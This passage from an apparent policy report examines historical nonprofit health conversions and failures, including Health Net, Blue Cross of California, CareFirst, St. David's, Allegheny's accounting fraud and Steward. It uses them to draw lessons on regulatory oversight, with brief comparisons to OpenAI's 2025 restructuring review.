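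Rival companies soon bid for Health Net, with an insurer offering $135 million, an investment group $200 million and the hospital company Humana $225 million. Health Net's managers objected that such prices would load the HMO with debt and force it to cut services. They may have been right, but the bids also showed that the official valuation was about half what a willing buyer would pay. By November the managers had raised their figure only to $127 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991).

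The state approved the conversion in February 1992 on different terms. The charity, the California Wellness Foundation, received cash and 80% of the new company. The American Prospect puts the cash at $300 million, while InfluenceWatch, citing a 1992 newspaper report, reports a $75 million donation. Both could be right if the $75 million was a first instalment. Foundation staff writing for Grantmakers In Health valued the deal at about $350 million at the time, roughly three times the first offer, and at more than $1 billion after later mergers.

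The 33 executives who bought the other 20% for $1.5 million still did extremely well. By April 1996 their shares were worth about $315 million, or 210 times what they had paid, and Greaves's $300,000 investment had grown to $31 million. Under the original plan, the managers would have owned all the stock, and the charity would have been owed a fixed sum that did not grow with the company. Taking shares instead protected the charity against a valuation mistake that no accountant could have ruled out in 1991.

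### Blue Cross of California and WellPoint

Blue Cross of California tried to convert without paying anything to charity. In August 1992 it proposed to put most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint Health Networks, and sell 20% of the subsidiary to the public, according to *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*, a company history. About 90% of the nonprofit's assets would move to WellPoint. Blue Cross called this a "restructuring" and argued that the law required a payment to charity only when an entire nonprofit became a for-profit company, while Blue Cross would still exist as a nonprofit and own most of WellPoint.

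This was a workaround, though Blue Cross also chose the design because the national Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association did not yet allow a for-profit company to hold the main licence to the Blue Cross name.

The Department of Corporations approved the plan around the end of 1992 without requiring any payment to charity. It did ask about insiders, and the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Blue Cross dropped a stock option plan for managers after talking to the department. The same managers would hold 98% of the votes in WellPoint.

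A state legislator later persuaded Blue Cross to give charities at least $5 million a year for 20 years. Those minimum payments total $100 million, the same amount Consumer Reports (2013) gives for Blue Cross's first offer, but at an interest rate of 7% they were worth only about $53 million up front.

Gary Mendoza, a new corporations commissioner, reopened the matter in August 1993 and rejected Blue Cross's answers in May 1994. That September, Blue Cross offered to put all the nonprofit's assets into a foundation. But Blue Cross's existing directors would have run the foundation, its tax category would have allowed political spending, and it could have funded research that helped WellPoint.

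The final deal created two foundations. Independent newcomers had a majority on the larger one's board. Former Blue Cross directors had a majority on the smaller one's, but its charter banned political activity and lobbying, and only the attorney general could approve changes to these protections. A merger would have supplied $1 billion in cash and about $2.3 billion in shares, but it collapsed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants' Deal Off*. Blue Cross and WellPoint then reorganised their finances in 1996 and funded the foundations with more than $3.2 billion.

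That was 32 times the $100 million offer, although some of the difference came from WellPoint's growth. The public could share in that growth because the nonprofit had kept 80% of WellPoint. If the nonprofit had sold the whole business in 1993, Mendoza would have had much less to recover.

Blue Cross used its two-company structure to argue that it legally didn't have to pay anything, but the state could still tell where the assets had gone. One commissioner accepted the argument and the next didn't. Blue Cross of Missouri tried a similar plan, moving about 75% of its assets into a subsidiary.

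### CareFirst

The best-documented case is CareFirst, which owned the nonprofit Blue Cross insurers of Maryland, Delaware and the Washington, D.C., area. In November 2001, it agreed to convert to a for-profit company and sell itself to WellPoint for $1.3 billion. Maryland's insurance commissioner, Steven Larsen, refused permission in March 2003. His report (Maryland Insurance Administration, 2003) draws on more than 85,000 pages of documents and 100 hours of testimony.

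CareFirst had run what looked like an auction between WellPoint and Trigon, Virginia's former Blue Cross plan. Trigon opened at $1.3 billion and WellPoint at $1.2 billion. CareFirst told WellPoint that its bid was not competitive, and WellPoint matched Trigon's. Nobody asked Trigon to raise its bid, though one of its executives testified that it would have. A banker on the deal had written in his notes, "how do we go about not choosing highest bidder?" Larsen concluded that CareFirst wanted a tie so that it could choose on other grounds.

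Larsen's own adviser, the investment firm Blackstone, valued CareFirst at $1.45 billion to $1.65 billion. WellPoint's final offer of $1.37 billion was $80 million below the low end of that range. Larsen thought even Blackstone's range might be too low, because no formula could measure what a rival would pay to keep WellPoint out of the region.

The other grounds included the bonuses and incentives that the original deal gave executives, which came to $68 million by Larsen's count. Press estimates ran from $33 million to $119 million, probably because they counted different payments. WellPoint's chief executive, Leonard Schaeffer, who had run Blue Cross of California during its restructuring, testified that he thought the bonuses were inappropriate but had to accept them to buy the company. When CareFirst dropped the bonuses in January 2003, WellPoint raised its price by about the same amount.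 The increase is unusually direct evidence that the bonuses would have come out of money that belonged to the public.

CareFirst's directors were supposed to prevent this, but much of what they heard was incomplete or wrong.

| Subject | What the directors heard or believed | What Larsen found |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier mergers | The chairman thought CareFirst had largely finished combining its insurers | Managers expected to spend perhaps $30 million to $50 million more on it |
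| Jobs | A sale to Trigon would cost 2,000 jobs | No staff analysis supported the figure |
| Choice of buyer | Rankings in April 2001 favoured WellPoint | Rankings a month earlier had favoured Trigon, and nobody clearly explained the change |
| Bonuses | The chairman testified that neither bidder had objected | Both had objected to CareFirst |
| The law | Written legal advice summarised the conversion statute | The advice left out the ban on insiders profiting |

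A lawyer for CareFirst testified that the last omission was inadvertent. The directors also ignored a warning from their lawyers that large payouts had caused trouble in an Ohio sale. The lawyers suggested paying bonuses only if the price beat a target set in advance, but the board did not take up the suggestion or ask whether the bonuses were legal. The articles of CareFirst's Maryland insurer required it to provide cover at "minimum cost and expense", but Larsen's staff found no mention of this duty in thousands of pages of board papers.

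CareFirst's three insurers and two competing bids made the directors' job harder, but Larsen thought the directors could have learned how the earlier mergers were going by asking "simple and direct questions." They relied on managers who stood to gain from the sale and on an investment bank that would earn $13 million if the sale closed.

Because the group spanned three jurisdictions, officials also came to disagree about who was in charge, even when they knew the facts. Maryland legislators worried that CareFirst might move its assets to Washington and convert there, so in 2002 they gave Larsen the power to revoke its Maryland certificate if it tried, according to California Healthline's *Maryland Legislators OK 'Strict Conditions' for Carefirst/WellPoint Deal*. After he rejected the sale, the state banned another conversion attempt for five years and ordered CareFirst to replace 10 of its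 12 Maryland directors. A settlement reduced the number of replacements to five, KFF Health News' *Judge Approves Agreement Allowing CareFirst To Continue To Use Blue Cross Blue* reported. Washington's insurance commissioner told CareFirst to ignore the Maryland law, according to Capital News Service's *Maryland, District Battle Over CareFirst's Future* (2003).

### Joint ventures and the test of control

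A nonprofit hospital could also bring in investors without selling. In a whole-hospital joint venture, the charity puts all its hospitals into a partnership with a for-profit company and keeps its tax exemption if the partnership still serves charitable purposes. In 1998 the IRS explained in Revenue Ruling 98-15 how it would judge such ventures. It looked for three signs that the charity had kept control: founding documents that put the charitable purpose first, a majority of the board for the charity, and a manager independent of the for-profit partner.

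St. David's, a charity that ran a hospital in Austin, Texas, had only the first when it formed a partnership with the hospital chain Columbia/HCA in 1996. Each partner chose half the board, and an HCA subsidiary called Galen managed the hospitals. The IRS withdrew St. David's tax exemption after an audit. The charity paid the tax, sued for a refund and won in the trial court.

St. David's argued that control was the wrong question, because its hospitals treated emergency patients who couldn't pay and did other charitable work. In *St. David's Health Care System versus United States of America* (2003), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit agreed that this work was important. But an exempt charity must also not substantially serve private interests, and the judges would presume that a partnership controlled by a for-profit company did so. They noted that St. David's had needed the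 deal to survive, while HCA only wanted to enter a new market, so the charity may have had to compromise on its mission. They then examined the charity's powers one at a time.

| Power | How it helped St. David's | Why the judges doubted it |
|---|---|---|
| Half the board seats | It could veto any board decision | It could not start anything without HCA's votes, and the board handled only major decisions |
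| A clause requiring charitable operation | Galen had to follow it | St. David's was unlikely to sue over every breach |
| Dismissing the manager | It could act alone if Galen endangered the exemption | Galen's contract ran to 2050, and its replacement might be no more charitable |
| Dismissing the chief executive | It could act alone | It took no action when he failed to produce required reports on charity care |
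| Dissolving the partnership | It could threaten to leave | The right applied only after a change in the law, and a two-year ban on competing in Austin would have finished St. David's but not HCA |

St. David's had a contractual right to a yearly report on charity care, but apparently nobody produced one until the IRS began its audit. The right did little for St. David's because it didn't insist on getting the reports.

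The appeals court sent the case back for trial because the facts on control were in dispute. Woods (2004), in *The Fifth Circuit's Decision in St. David's Health Care System*, called this a significant victory for the IRS. But in March 2004 a jury decided that St. David's had kept control, and the government did not appeal, although nearly $40 million was at stake, according to *U.S. won't appeal jury verdict in St. David's case* (2004). The legal test survived the verdict, and lawyers still read the appeals court's opinion as support for the IRS's approach, as Mondaq's *IRS Preserves Right to Appeal St. David's Decision* noted. A charity with half the votes can pass that test, but it has to prove that its other powers work in practice.

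### What the conversion statutes added

California passed a conversion law in 1995 modelled on the Blue Cross settlement, and Maryland followed in 1998. Each main tool in these laws addresses a failure in an earlier deal.

| Tool | How the law provides it | The earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| A broad definition of conversion | Maryland's law covers joint ventures, share offerings and transfers of a substantial part of the assets | Blue Cross of California moved its business into a subsidiary and denied that it had converted |
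| Approval in advance | A California health plan must get the regulator's consent and set aside its fair market value for charity | The state secured the Blue Cross money three years after the assets moved |
| Independent valuation | Maryland's commissioner may hire experts | Regulators accepted low figures from the companies |
| Notice and a public hearing | Maryland requires at least one hearing | Health Net applied without an announcement |
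| A ban on insider gain | Maryland bars insiders from taking public assets and, since 2002, from receiving any payment for the deal except pay for continued work | Health Net's executives made fortunes |

Maryland's commissioner also cannot approve a conversion unless he finds it to be in the public interest. WellPoint refused to give Larsen important data on how it priced insurance, so he could not properly test whether the sale would make coverage less affordable. On executive pay, where CareFirst's experts disagreed with his, he ruled against the company because it had the burden of proof. Under a rule like that, a company that withholds information hurts its own chance of approval.

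Evidence that the statutes worked comes mostly from individual cases, where it is hard to separate the effect of the law from that of the official applying it. When Maryland's Blue Cross plan proposed a conversion in the mid-1990s, the commissioner at the time had not planned a public hearing until the Baltimore Sun drew attention to the deal. In reviewing the later CareFirst sale, Larsen held hearings around the state and posted the filings, transcripts and expert reports online. The law required only one hearing, and Community Catalyst, an advocacy group that advised opponents of the sale, credited Larsen's use of his discretion. Its *Analyzing the CareFirst Decision* (2003) observed that many other states held just one hearing, often soon after the application.

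The group also said it had helped preserve more than $16 billion in health assets since 1997. That figure measures money saved for charity, which is easier to count than the effect on patients. In 1995 the newly converted Blue Cross business in California spent 73% of its revenue on health care, compared with 97% at the nonprofit Kaiser, according to medical association figures in The American Prospect. The gap doesn't show what conversion did, because Kaiser employed its own doctors and was a very different organisation. Larsen's consultants studied the foundations from other conversions, but regulators had considered at least four of the converted plans to be failing, which made them a poor guide to a healthy insurer like CareFirst. The foundations also don't simply replace the old insurer's work. Managed Care's *Health Plan Foundations* found that most of them define health broadly and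 pay for projects such as preventing violence and teenage pregnancy.

The 2025 review of OpenAI had some of these tools. Regulators scrutinized the deal before it closed, and Delaware had outside financial advice. The charity received shares, as Health Net's had, and kept the power to appoint the company's directors. St. David's got only half of the board, and no foundation in the three insurance cases got the power to appoint directors. But the public got no file of evidence like Maryland's, and California's attorney general relied on what OpenAI told him. CareFirst had to prove its case to a commissioner who questioned its executives under oath and in public.

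## Allegheny: a hospital group whose structure hid its losses

In the insurance conversions, officials could usually trace the assets once they decided to look. The Allegheny Health, Education and Research Foundation, a Pennsylvania nonprofit, is a harder case because its managers used its affiliates to hide losses from its boards of trustees and its bondholders. Allegheny filed for bankruptcy on 21 July 1998 with $1.3 billion in debt and 65,000 creditors. It had no stockholders and was not trying to convert, so pressure to make profits for stockholders can't explain what happened.

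*The Fall of the House of AHERF* (2000), by Burns, Cacciamani and colleagues, calls Allegheny's collapse the nation's largest nonprofit health care failure. It blames managers, trustees, auditors and the bond market.

### Growth by acquisition

Sherif Abdelhak became chief executive in 1986. In the 1980s the group was one prosperous Pittsburgh hospital, Allegheny General, with $67 million in debt and a 15% margin, according to *The Patient Died*, Knowledge at Wharton's summary of the Burns article. Abdelhak wanted to build an "integrated delivery system", in which the group's doctors would refer patients to its hospitals, its medical schools would staff them, and specialist care would earn the money. The idea was popular, and other Philadelphia hospital systems tried it too.

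By 1997 Allegheny had bought two medical schools, more than a dozen hospitals and hundreds of doctors' practices. Many of them were already losing money. Some doctors received guaranteed salaries of $220,000 to $250,000 for five years, under contracts that gave Allegheny no way to monitor how much they worked. The group's debt reached about $1.1 billion in 1997, just as public and private insurers cut what they paid hospitals.

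### Ten boards and five groups of borrowers

The hospitals and schools became subsidiaries of the Allegheny parent, which ran their central services but did not take on their existing debts. Sets of subsidiaries formed "obligated groups", in which each member was liable for the whole group's debt. Allegheny had five of these groups by 1997. The most important here, Delaware Valley, contained most of the Philadelphia hospitals that Allegheny bought before 1996.

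Ten boards oversaw Allegheny's operations. The parent's own board had 25 to 35 members, about twice as many as consultants recommended. Few people sat on more than one board, so a trustee of the Pittsburgh hospital could easily know very little about the Philadelphia hospitals its money was supporting. OpenAI has the opposite design, with nearly the same people on both its boards.

Abdelhak, the main exception, sat on seven boards, including the parent's, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania in *Official Committee of Unsecured Creditors v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2007). David McConnell, the chief financial officer, was treasurer or assistant treasurer of five subsidiaries, and his department at the parent prepared most of the financial statements. A forensic accountant working for the creditors concluded that the two men had deliberately put financial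 management "in boxes" so that everyone else saw only one piece.

The parent's board received consolidated accounts audited by Coopers & Lybrand, but these gave a false picture of the group. For the year to June 1996, Coopers also audited Delaware Valley's own accounts. For the following year, when Allegheny made its largest hidden transfers, Coopers audited only the consolidated accounts, though attached schedules broke down the results by unit.

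### Cash and charitable gifts

Allegheny's bylaws let the parent move cash out of a subsidiary without the subsidiary's consent or the parent board's knowledge. Managers used this power to support the Philadelphia operations with money from the western Pennsylvania hospitals. The parent's board discovered the transfers in 1997 and set up a committee to approve any further transfers. Knowledge at Wharton reported that Abdelhak bypassed the board again in April 1998. That month he also ordered the repayment of an $89 million loan from a group of banks that included Mellon, without discussing it with the board. Five trustees, including the chairman, were current or former Mellon directors or executives.

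Allegheny also spent gifts that donors had restricted to particular uses, such as medical research. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, alleged that managers had moved this money into the general operating account, where it mixed with other funds and went mostly toward the hospitals' running costs, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Up to $30-Million for Charity in Pennsylvania Hospital Settlement* (2002).

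His office took a long time to work out how much was missing. In August 1998 it began reviewing $195 million in restricted gifts. That October it announced that at least $8.5 million was missing from 23 funds, and in 2000 it sought nearly $79 million in court. Mixing the money probably slowed this work. A stand-alone hospital could also have raided its endowment, but Allegheny's pooled account let a gift to one hospital pay another's bills.

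### How a transfer became a profit

A hospital must estimate how much patients and insurers owe it but will never pay. It sets up a bad debt reserve for that amount and records an expense, which lowers its income. When it later gives up on a bill, it charges the loss to the reserve, so its income doesn't fall again. A hospital that gets a reserve without recording the expense can therefore write off unpaid bills and still report a profit.

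In October 1996 Allegheny decided to write off about $81 million in unpaid bills owed to Delaware Valley. According to the SEC's *Allegheny Health, Education and Research Foundation* (2000), an order that Allegheny settled without admitting or denying the findings, it should have added about $40 million to the reserve for the year that had ended in June. It added nothing and reported income of $27 million for Delaware Valley before certain one-off items. The additional expense would have turned that income into a loss of about $13 million.

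By June 1997 the write-offs had reached about $111 million. Allegheny covered most of them with $99.6 million in reserves from the Graduate hospitals, a struggling Philadelphia group it had recently acquired. When the hospitals set up these reserves, the hospitals belonged to a separate company that Allegheny controlled but left out of its consolidated accounts, so the cost never reduced Allegheny's reported income. Allegheny then moved the reserves to Delaware Valley through transactions between affiliates. About $40 million of the reserves made up for the previous year's shortfall, so the SEC treated the other $59.6 million as false income for 1997.

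Another false entry involved the Lockhart Trusts, which an independent trustee held partly for Allegheny's benefit. Allegheny was entitled to the trusts' income but not their capital gains, yet it counted $54.7 million of their assets as its own income. The trustee had warned senior managers in writing in November 1996 that only the income was available to Allegheny. The managers discussed the letter but didn't correct the accounts.

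| Allegheny's consolidated result, year to June 1997 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Net income as reported | 21.9 |
| False income from the transferred reserves | −59.6 |
| False income from the Lockhart Trusts | −54.7 |
| Result without the false income | −92.4 |

The creditors later claimed that the true loss was even larger, about $130 million.

### What bondholders could read

Allegheny published the 1997 figures in February 1998, less than six months before the bankruptcy. Its report to bondholders said that Delaware Valley's unpaid bills had fallen by $50.7 million because the group had become better at collecting them, but the drop actually came from the transferred reserves.

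The transfers left a trace in the report, which showed that Centennial, the obligated group containing Graduate's Philadelphia hospitals, had gone from being owed $48.8 million by its affiliates to owing them $100.2 million. The report gave several reasons for this $149 million swing but didn't mention the reserves. A careful investor might have asked about the swing but could not have learned from the published accounts which dealings between affiliates had caused it.

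Credit ratings falsely reassured investors for a different reason. Allegheny refinanced Delaware Valley's bonds in June 1996 with backing from PNC Bank and the insurer MBIA. The insured bonds received the top rating, Aaa, which reflected MBIA's finances and not the hospitals'. The rating agency Moody's had privately judged Allegheny's operations weak, but at the time it normally published such a judgement only if the borrower asked. Moody's released the underlying rating, a very poor B3, 13 days before the bankruptcy. A single hospital could have bought the same insurance, so Allegheny's many entities did not cause this gap.

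| Overseer | What it could see | When it acted |
|---|---|---|
| Parent board | False accounts for the whole group; the acquisitions it approved | Restricted cash transfers in 1997; removed Abdelhak and McConnell in June 1998 |
| Subsidiary boards | Mainly their own operations | No known action against the transfers, which did not need their consent |
| Coopers & Lybrand | The consolidated accounts and, the SEC alleged, the reserve transfers | Approved the accounts in both years |
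| Trustee of the Lockhart Trusts | The trusts' terms and how Allegheny had classified them | Warned managers in November 1996 |
| MBIA and PNC Bank | Financial reports that Delaware Valley owed them by contract | Joined the creditors' committee after the bankruptcy |
| Moody's | Signs of weak operations | Published its underlying rating on 8 July 1998 |
| Pennsylvania's attorney general | Records of charitable funds, once his office investigated | Announced a review on 14 August 1998 |
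| SEC | Public reports to bondholders | Brought charges in May 2000 |

The parent's trustees learned how bad the group's finances were from people outside the finance department. In the spring of 1998, unpaid suppliers complained to them directly and doctors at Allegheny General threatened to quit over a lack of resources, according to Judge Ambro's opinion for the federal appeals court in *Official Committee of Unsecured Creditors v. PricewaterhouseCoopers* (2010).

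### Penalties and recoveries

Pennsylvania's attorney general initially brought nearly 1,500 charges against Abdelhak, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *AHERF It May Have Started with a Bang*. In August 2002 a state judge threw out nearly 300 counts about the endowments. The judge reasoned that Abdelhak was not an owner, so he had gained only by continuing to draw his salary and benefits while Allegheny survived (Horty Springer's *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Abdelhak*). Nonprofits have no owners, which is supposed to protect donors, but here it weakened the case that Abdelhak had misused their gifts. He pleaded no contest to one misdemeanour and spent about three months in jail.

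McConnell avoided a trial by entering a programme for first-time offenders. Wilcox (2002) reported in *AHERF deal gives $90M to creditors* that he had to repay $16,700 for a private box at Pittsburgh's Three Rivers Stadium. The SEC fined McConnell and the lead audit partner, William Buettner, $40,000 each, and the finance chief for the Philadelphia region $25,000. It had alleged that Buettner and two colleagues helped plan the reserve transfers and then ran the audit so as to hide them. The three auditors settled without admitting or denying the allegation, and accepted restrictions on their work for two to four years.

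A 2002 settlement raised $93.7 million for creditors and charities. Allegheny's insurers paid $56 million of it and Mellon paid $28 million. Fisher's office expected to recover almost half of the missing charitable money over time. Unsecured creditors received about 12 cents on the dollar. Tenet, a for-profit chain, bought the Philadelphia hospitals for $345 million, at least $155 million less than earlier bids had suggested they were worth.

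The creditors also sued Coopers' successor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, on Allegheny's behalf for more than $1 billion. In 2007 the district court ruled that the managers' fraud counted as Allegheny's own, so Allegheny could not hold its auditor liable. The appeals court revived the case in 2010, after Pennsylvania's Supreme Court had advised that an auditor who colluded with managers could not use that defence, though a merely negligent one still might. PricewaterhouseCoopers settled in 2013 for an undisclosed amount.

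### Complexity, fraud or passive trustees

The Allegheny case shows that affiliates can give managers a way to deceive overseers that they wouldn't have at a single hospital. But Allegheny's managers also broke an accounting rule each time they reported a false profit, so the case doesn't show that complexity would have hidden the losses if they had reported honestly.

False income over the two years came to $154.3 million. Managers could have produced $94.7 million of it at a stand-alone hospital, by leaving the reserve too low in 1996 and misclassifying the Lockhart Trusts in 1997. The other $59.6 million, or 39%, depended on having an affiliate outside the consolidated accounts. The Graduate reserves also kept the 1996 shortfall of $40 million hidden the following year. Including that amount, the structure helped to hide about 65% of the total.

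The group could be understood despite its many entities. Both sides in the auditor lawsuit accepted that finance staff had prepared schedules showing the reported results next to the real ones, and had given them to Abdelhak and McConnell. If the staff could do that for two executives, they could have done it for the board. An honest audit might also have revealed the real results, although PricewaterhouseCoopers argued that Coopers had never audited the Graduate hospitals, where the reserves came from. Dividing a group's accounts between auditors, or leaving some of them unaudited, can make a transfer harder to check.

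Abdelhak's dominance explains some things that the group's complex structure does not. IRE (1999), an association of investigative journalists, summarised a Pittsburgh Post-Gazette series that described almost total control by one man and his "board cronies". When he went around the board in April 1998, the trustees already knew about the earlier transfers and had created a committee to stop them. More information about the structure would not have made him obey the board. But bondholders and insurers did not answer to Abdelhak, and he needed false accounts to mislead them.

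The trustees are the hardest to judge. Several testified that they would have stopped the acquisitions if they had known the accounts were wrong. The district judge was unimpressed, because many of them ran large companies and they had approved buying the Graduate hospitals despite press reports that those hospitals were in financial distress. In the autumn of 1997, Abdelhak also announced in an in-house publication that payment cuts and rising expenses had cost the group $110 million. Still, a trustee who believed that Allegheny was making a profit had some reason to think it could absorb such losses. Because the auditor settled, no jury decided whether accurate accounts would have made the board act sooner.

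## Hospital sales approved with conditions: Steward and Mission Health

Pennsylvania's attorney general began reviewing Allegheny only after it had gone bankrupt. But when a nonprofit hospital group sells itself to a for-profit buyer, the attorney general can usually review the deal beforehand and insist on conditions. The attorneys general of Massachusetts and North Carolina did this in 2010 and 2019, long enough ago to see whether the conditions worked.

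### The conditions on Caritas Christi

Caritas Christi was a Catholic charity with six hospitals in eastern Massachusetts. Its buildings were outdated, and it had underfunded the pensions of about 13,000 current and former employees. After a search of nearly four years, it agreed to sell to Steward, a new company backed by the private equity firm Cerberus. Steward would pay $495 million, mostly by taking over the pensions and debts.

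Martha Coakley, then attorney general, supported the sale. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Statement of the Attorney General as to the Caritas Christi Transaction* (2010) concluded that without it the pensions would stay at risk and at least one hospital would probably close. Steward accepted these main conditions:

| Condition | Duration |
|---|---|
| Keep all six hospitals and their psychiatric beds open | Three years, then two more in which Steward could close a hospital only after two years of losses, an 18-month review and six months' notice |
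| No stock market listing, no sale of the company or a hospital, no borrowing to pay dividends | Three years |
| Spend $400 million on the hospitals | Four years |
| Pay $1.5 million for the state to study the sale's effects, and supply information | Five years |
| Cooperate with the attorney general's inquiries as if Steward were a charity | No end date stated |

Members of the public had asked for longer terms, including up to ten years without closures and seven without a sale. Coakley replied that guaranteeing all six hospitals could endanger the whole group for the sake of one or two, and that Steward would want to cut its other commitments in return. She also pointed out that every Massachusetts hospital to close in the previous 20 years had belonged to a charity or a public body. She had little room to bargain because no other bidder would take on Caritas's debts and pensions. Nearly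 all the protections would expire by the end of 2015.

### What the monitors found

In January 2013, Coakley published *Interim Reports on Steward Health Care System* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2013). According to a Brookings timeline (2026), the reports covered Steward's first year, and Coakley said one year of data could not predict how the company would perform.

Steward broke its most important promise the following year. When it bought Quincy Medical Center in 2011, it had agreed to keep a hospital in the city for ten years. On 6 November 2014 it told the state that it would close the hospital by the end of December, although state law required 90 days' notice. The hospital closed after little more than three years under Steward. In January 2015 the attorney general's office agreed not to enforce the promise. In return, Steward would run an emergency facility in Quincy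 until the end of 2016 and some other services until October 2018. The hospital had been losing patients and money, so suing to keep it open might not have achieved much.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office published its last monitoring report on 30 December 2015, under Coakley's successor, Maura Healey. *Reports on Steward Health Care System* (2015) listed the public's original fears, including that Steward would sell assets for a quick profit, and found that the "most dire" had not come true. But Steward had lost $78.4 million in 2014 and ended the year with only enough cash to operate for 2.25 days.

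The report also showed how the group's structure could mislead. Steward's hospitals appeared to go from a combined operating loss of $18.4 million in 2013 to a profit of $14.4 million in 2014. But the hospitals' depreciation costs had fallen by $31 million while the parent company's rose by $34 million, which suggested that Steward had moved assets from the hospitals to the parent. With the $31 million added back, the hospitals would have lost about $17 million. Someone who saw only the hospitals' results would have thought they were recovering, but Healey's staff could see the shift because they had audited accounts for the whole group, broken down by company.

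### The land sale and the missing accounts

In 2016 Steward sold its Massachusetts hospital properties to Medical Properties Trust (MPT), a listed property company, for $1.25 billion and leased them back, WBUR (2024) reported. The hospitals then had to pay rent on buildings Steward had owned. The three-year ban on selling a hospital's assets had expired, so nobody had to decide whether it covered the land. In 2021 MPT agreed to sell an infrastructure fund a half interest in eight Massachusetts hospitals, valuing the eight at about $1.78 billion, according to Macquarie (2021), the fund's manager.

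Meanwhile, Steward was withholding its accounts from the Center for Health Information and Analysis (CHIA), the state agency that collects hospitals' financial data. CHIA began fining the company in September 2014. Healey's office had Steward's audited 2014 accounts when it published its 2015 report, but CHIA still did not. Steward later sent CHIA heavily redacted reports for 2014 and 2015 and nothing for 2016, according to *Steward Health Care withholds financial information amid growth* in Becker's Hospital Review.

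The fines eventually passed $300,000, less than 0.02% of Steward's patient revenue for 2014. Instead of paying, Steward sued, arguing that CHIA had no authority to collect the accounts and "no apparent will to keep private" what they contained (Becker's Hospital Review, *Steward Health Care sues Massachusetts to avoid financial disclosures*). Steward's concern about confidentiality was fair, because the state had released some of its information to journalists, but that was a reason to limit publication, not to withhold the accounts from the agency.

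In 2023 a judge ordered Steward to hand over complete accounts, and Steward appealed. In February 2024 Healey, by then governor, set a deadline for the documents, which Steward missed, according to WBUR's *Steward Health Care has kept financial information secret for years* (2024). Steward said it had shared tens of thousands of pages and played with its "cards face up". Kate Walsh, the state's health secretary, said her staff were "particularly stymied" in trying to understand how the Massachusetts hospitals fitted into the corporate structure.

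### What the structure hid

Walsh's complaint is the best evidence that complexity mattered. By 2024 Steward was a national group based in Dallas, and Massachusetts needed to know how much of the money from hospitals in the state had gone to the parent, the landlord or hospitals elsewhere. Healey told Steward in a letter published by the Commonwealth that the state had "no insight" into how the company allocated its resources.

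Other important facts were easier to find, as the table shows.

| Fact | Who had it | Why the state lacked or missed it |
|---|---|---|
| How money moved between the Massachusetts hospitals and the rest of the group | Steward | The group was complicated, and Steward withheld the accounts that would have helped explain it |
| The group's full audited accounts after 2014 | Steward | Steward refused to file them |
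| Losses of more than $800 million from 2017 to 2020 | Steward and MPT | The figures became public partly through MPT's filings |
| $50 million in unpaid rent | Steward and MPT | MPT announced it in January 2024, when the crisis was already far advanced |
| Unpaid suppliers | The courts, in nearly 130 lawsuits | Regulators did not routinely track such cases |

The leases made some of Steward's finances more visible because Steward was private but its landlord, MPT, had to report to stockholders. Steward supplied 30% of MPT's revenue in 2020, according to a press summary from the American Bankruptcy Institute. Brookings' *Lessons from the collapse of Steward Health Care* reports the lawsuits, and also found that the main federal reports on hospitals' finances and quality had not revealed how fragile the company was.

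Weak enforcement made matters worse. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Center for Health Information and Analysis*, a state audit of the agency of that name (CHIA), found that hospitals had filed late 585 times without receiving a written notice and that CHIA had not imposed $1.6 million in potential fines. CHIA also never collected audited accounts from ten hospitals, including Steward's Morton Hospital. Those ten included hospitals that Steward did not own, so the state hospital association's claim that every hospital except Steward's had reported its finances is hard to accept. Becker's Hospital Review's *Massachusetts hospital audit finds 'startling' lack of oversight* reported that CHIA completed no profile of the health system for any of Steward's eight hospitals.

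### Bankruptcy and a new law

Steward filed for bankruptcy in May 2024 with 31 hospitals in eight states and more than $9 billion in debt. Massachusetts advanced it $30 million in August and $42 million in September to keep hospitals open until new owners took over, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Judge Approves Sale of Six Steward Hospitals in Bankruptcy Milestone*. Together, the two payments were 48 times what Steward had paid for five years of monitoring. The Boston Globe's *Steward hospital sales can close today* (2024) reported that the buyers of the six Massachusetts hospitals were nonprofits.

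People still disagree about the cause of Steward's troubles. *The Pillaging of Steward Health Care*, a report by the campaign group Private Equity Stakeholder Project, blames Cerberus and Medical Properties Trust (MPT). In a letter to the US Senate, MPT (2024) replied that rent is "virtually never" why a hospital struggles, since labour and supplies cost far more. The 2015 monitoring report had suggested another cause, a market that favoured more expensive hospitals. Full accounts would have helped the state weigh these explanations while it could still act.

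Massachusetts appealed Steward's bankruptcy liquidation plan, and in November 2025 the plan's administrators asked a Texas federal court to dismiss the appeal, according to *Steward Health Says Mass. Appeal Moot In Ch. 11 Deal Fight* (Wittenberg, 2025).

In January 2025, Healey signed a new oversight law that focuses on making private equity's investments in health care more transparent, according to the Massachusetts Health & Hospital Association's *A Transparent Look at Healthcare Transparency* (2025). The added disclosure should show regulators more about investors and landlords that the old rules did not cover. But Steward already had a legal duty to file its accounts and ignored it for most of a decade, so regulators will also need to be willing to enforce the new law.

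### Mission Health's ten-year promise

North Carolina's attorney general obtained longer commitments. Mission Health, a nonprofit with six hospitals around Asheville, agreed in August 2018 to sell to HCA, the for-profit chain that had been St. David's partner in Texas. HCA paid $1.5 billion, according to Jones's *New Attorney General Says He Will Keep Fighting HCA in Court*. The proceeds went to a new foundation, the Dogwood Health Trust, and the terms provided for an independent monitor to check that HCA kept its commitments.

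For ten years from January 2019, HCA may not sell or close Mission Hospital. It must also keep providing a list of services there, including cancer care and emergency care. An advisory board can agree to exceptions, and HCA is excused if events beyond its control make a service impossible or commercially unreasonable to provide. After ten years the promises continue in a weaker form, and HCA may stop a service if it lacks the qualified staff to provide it.

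The contract doesn't define "discontinue", and for most services it sets no minimum for quality, staffing or the number of patients. Emergency care must be "generally consistent" with the hospital's trauma programme at the time of the sale, but the contract doesn't define that phrase either. An independent monitor checking HCA against these terms could report that cancer care still existed, but had no contractual standard for saying it had become too poor or too scarce.

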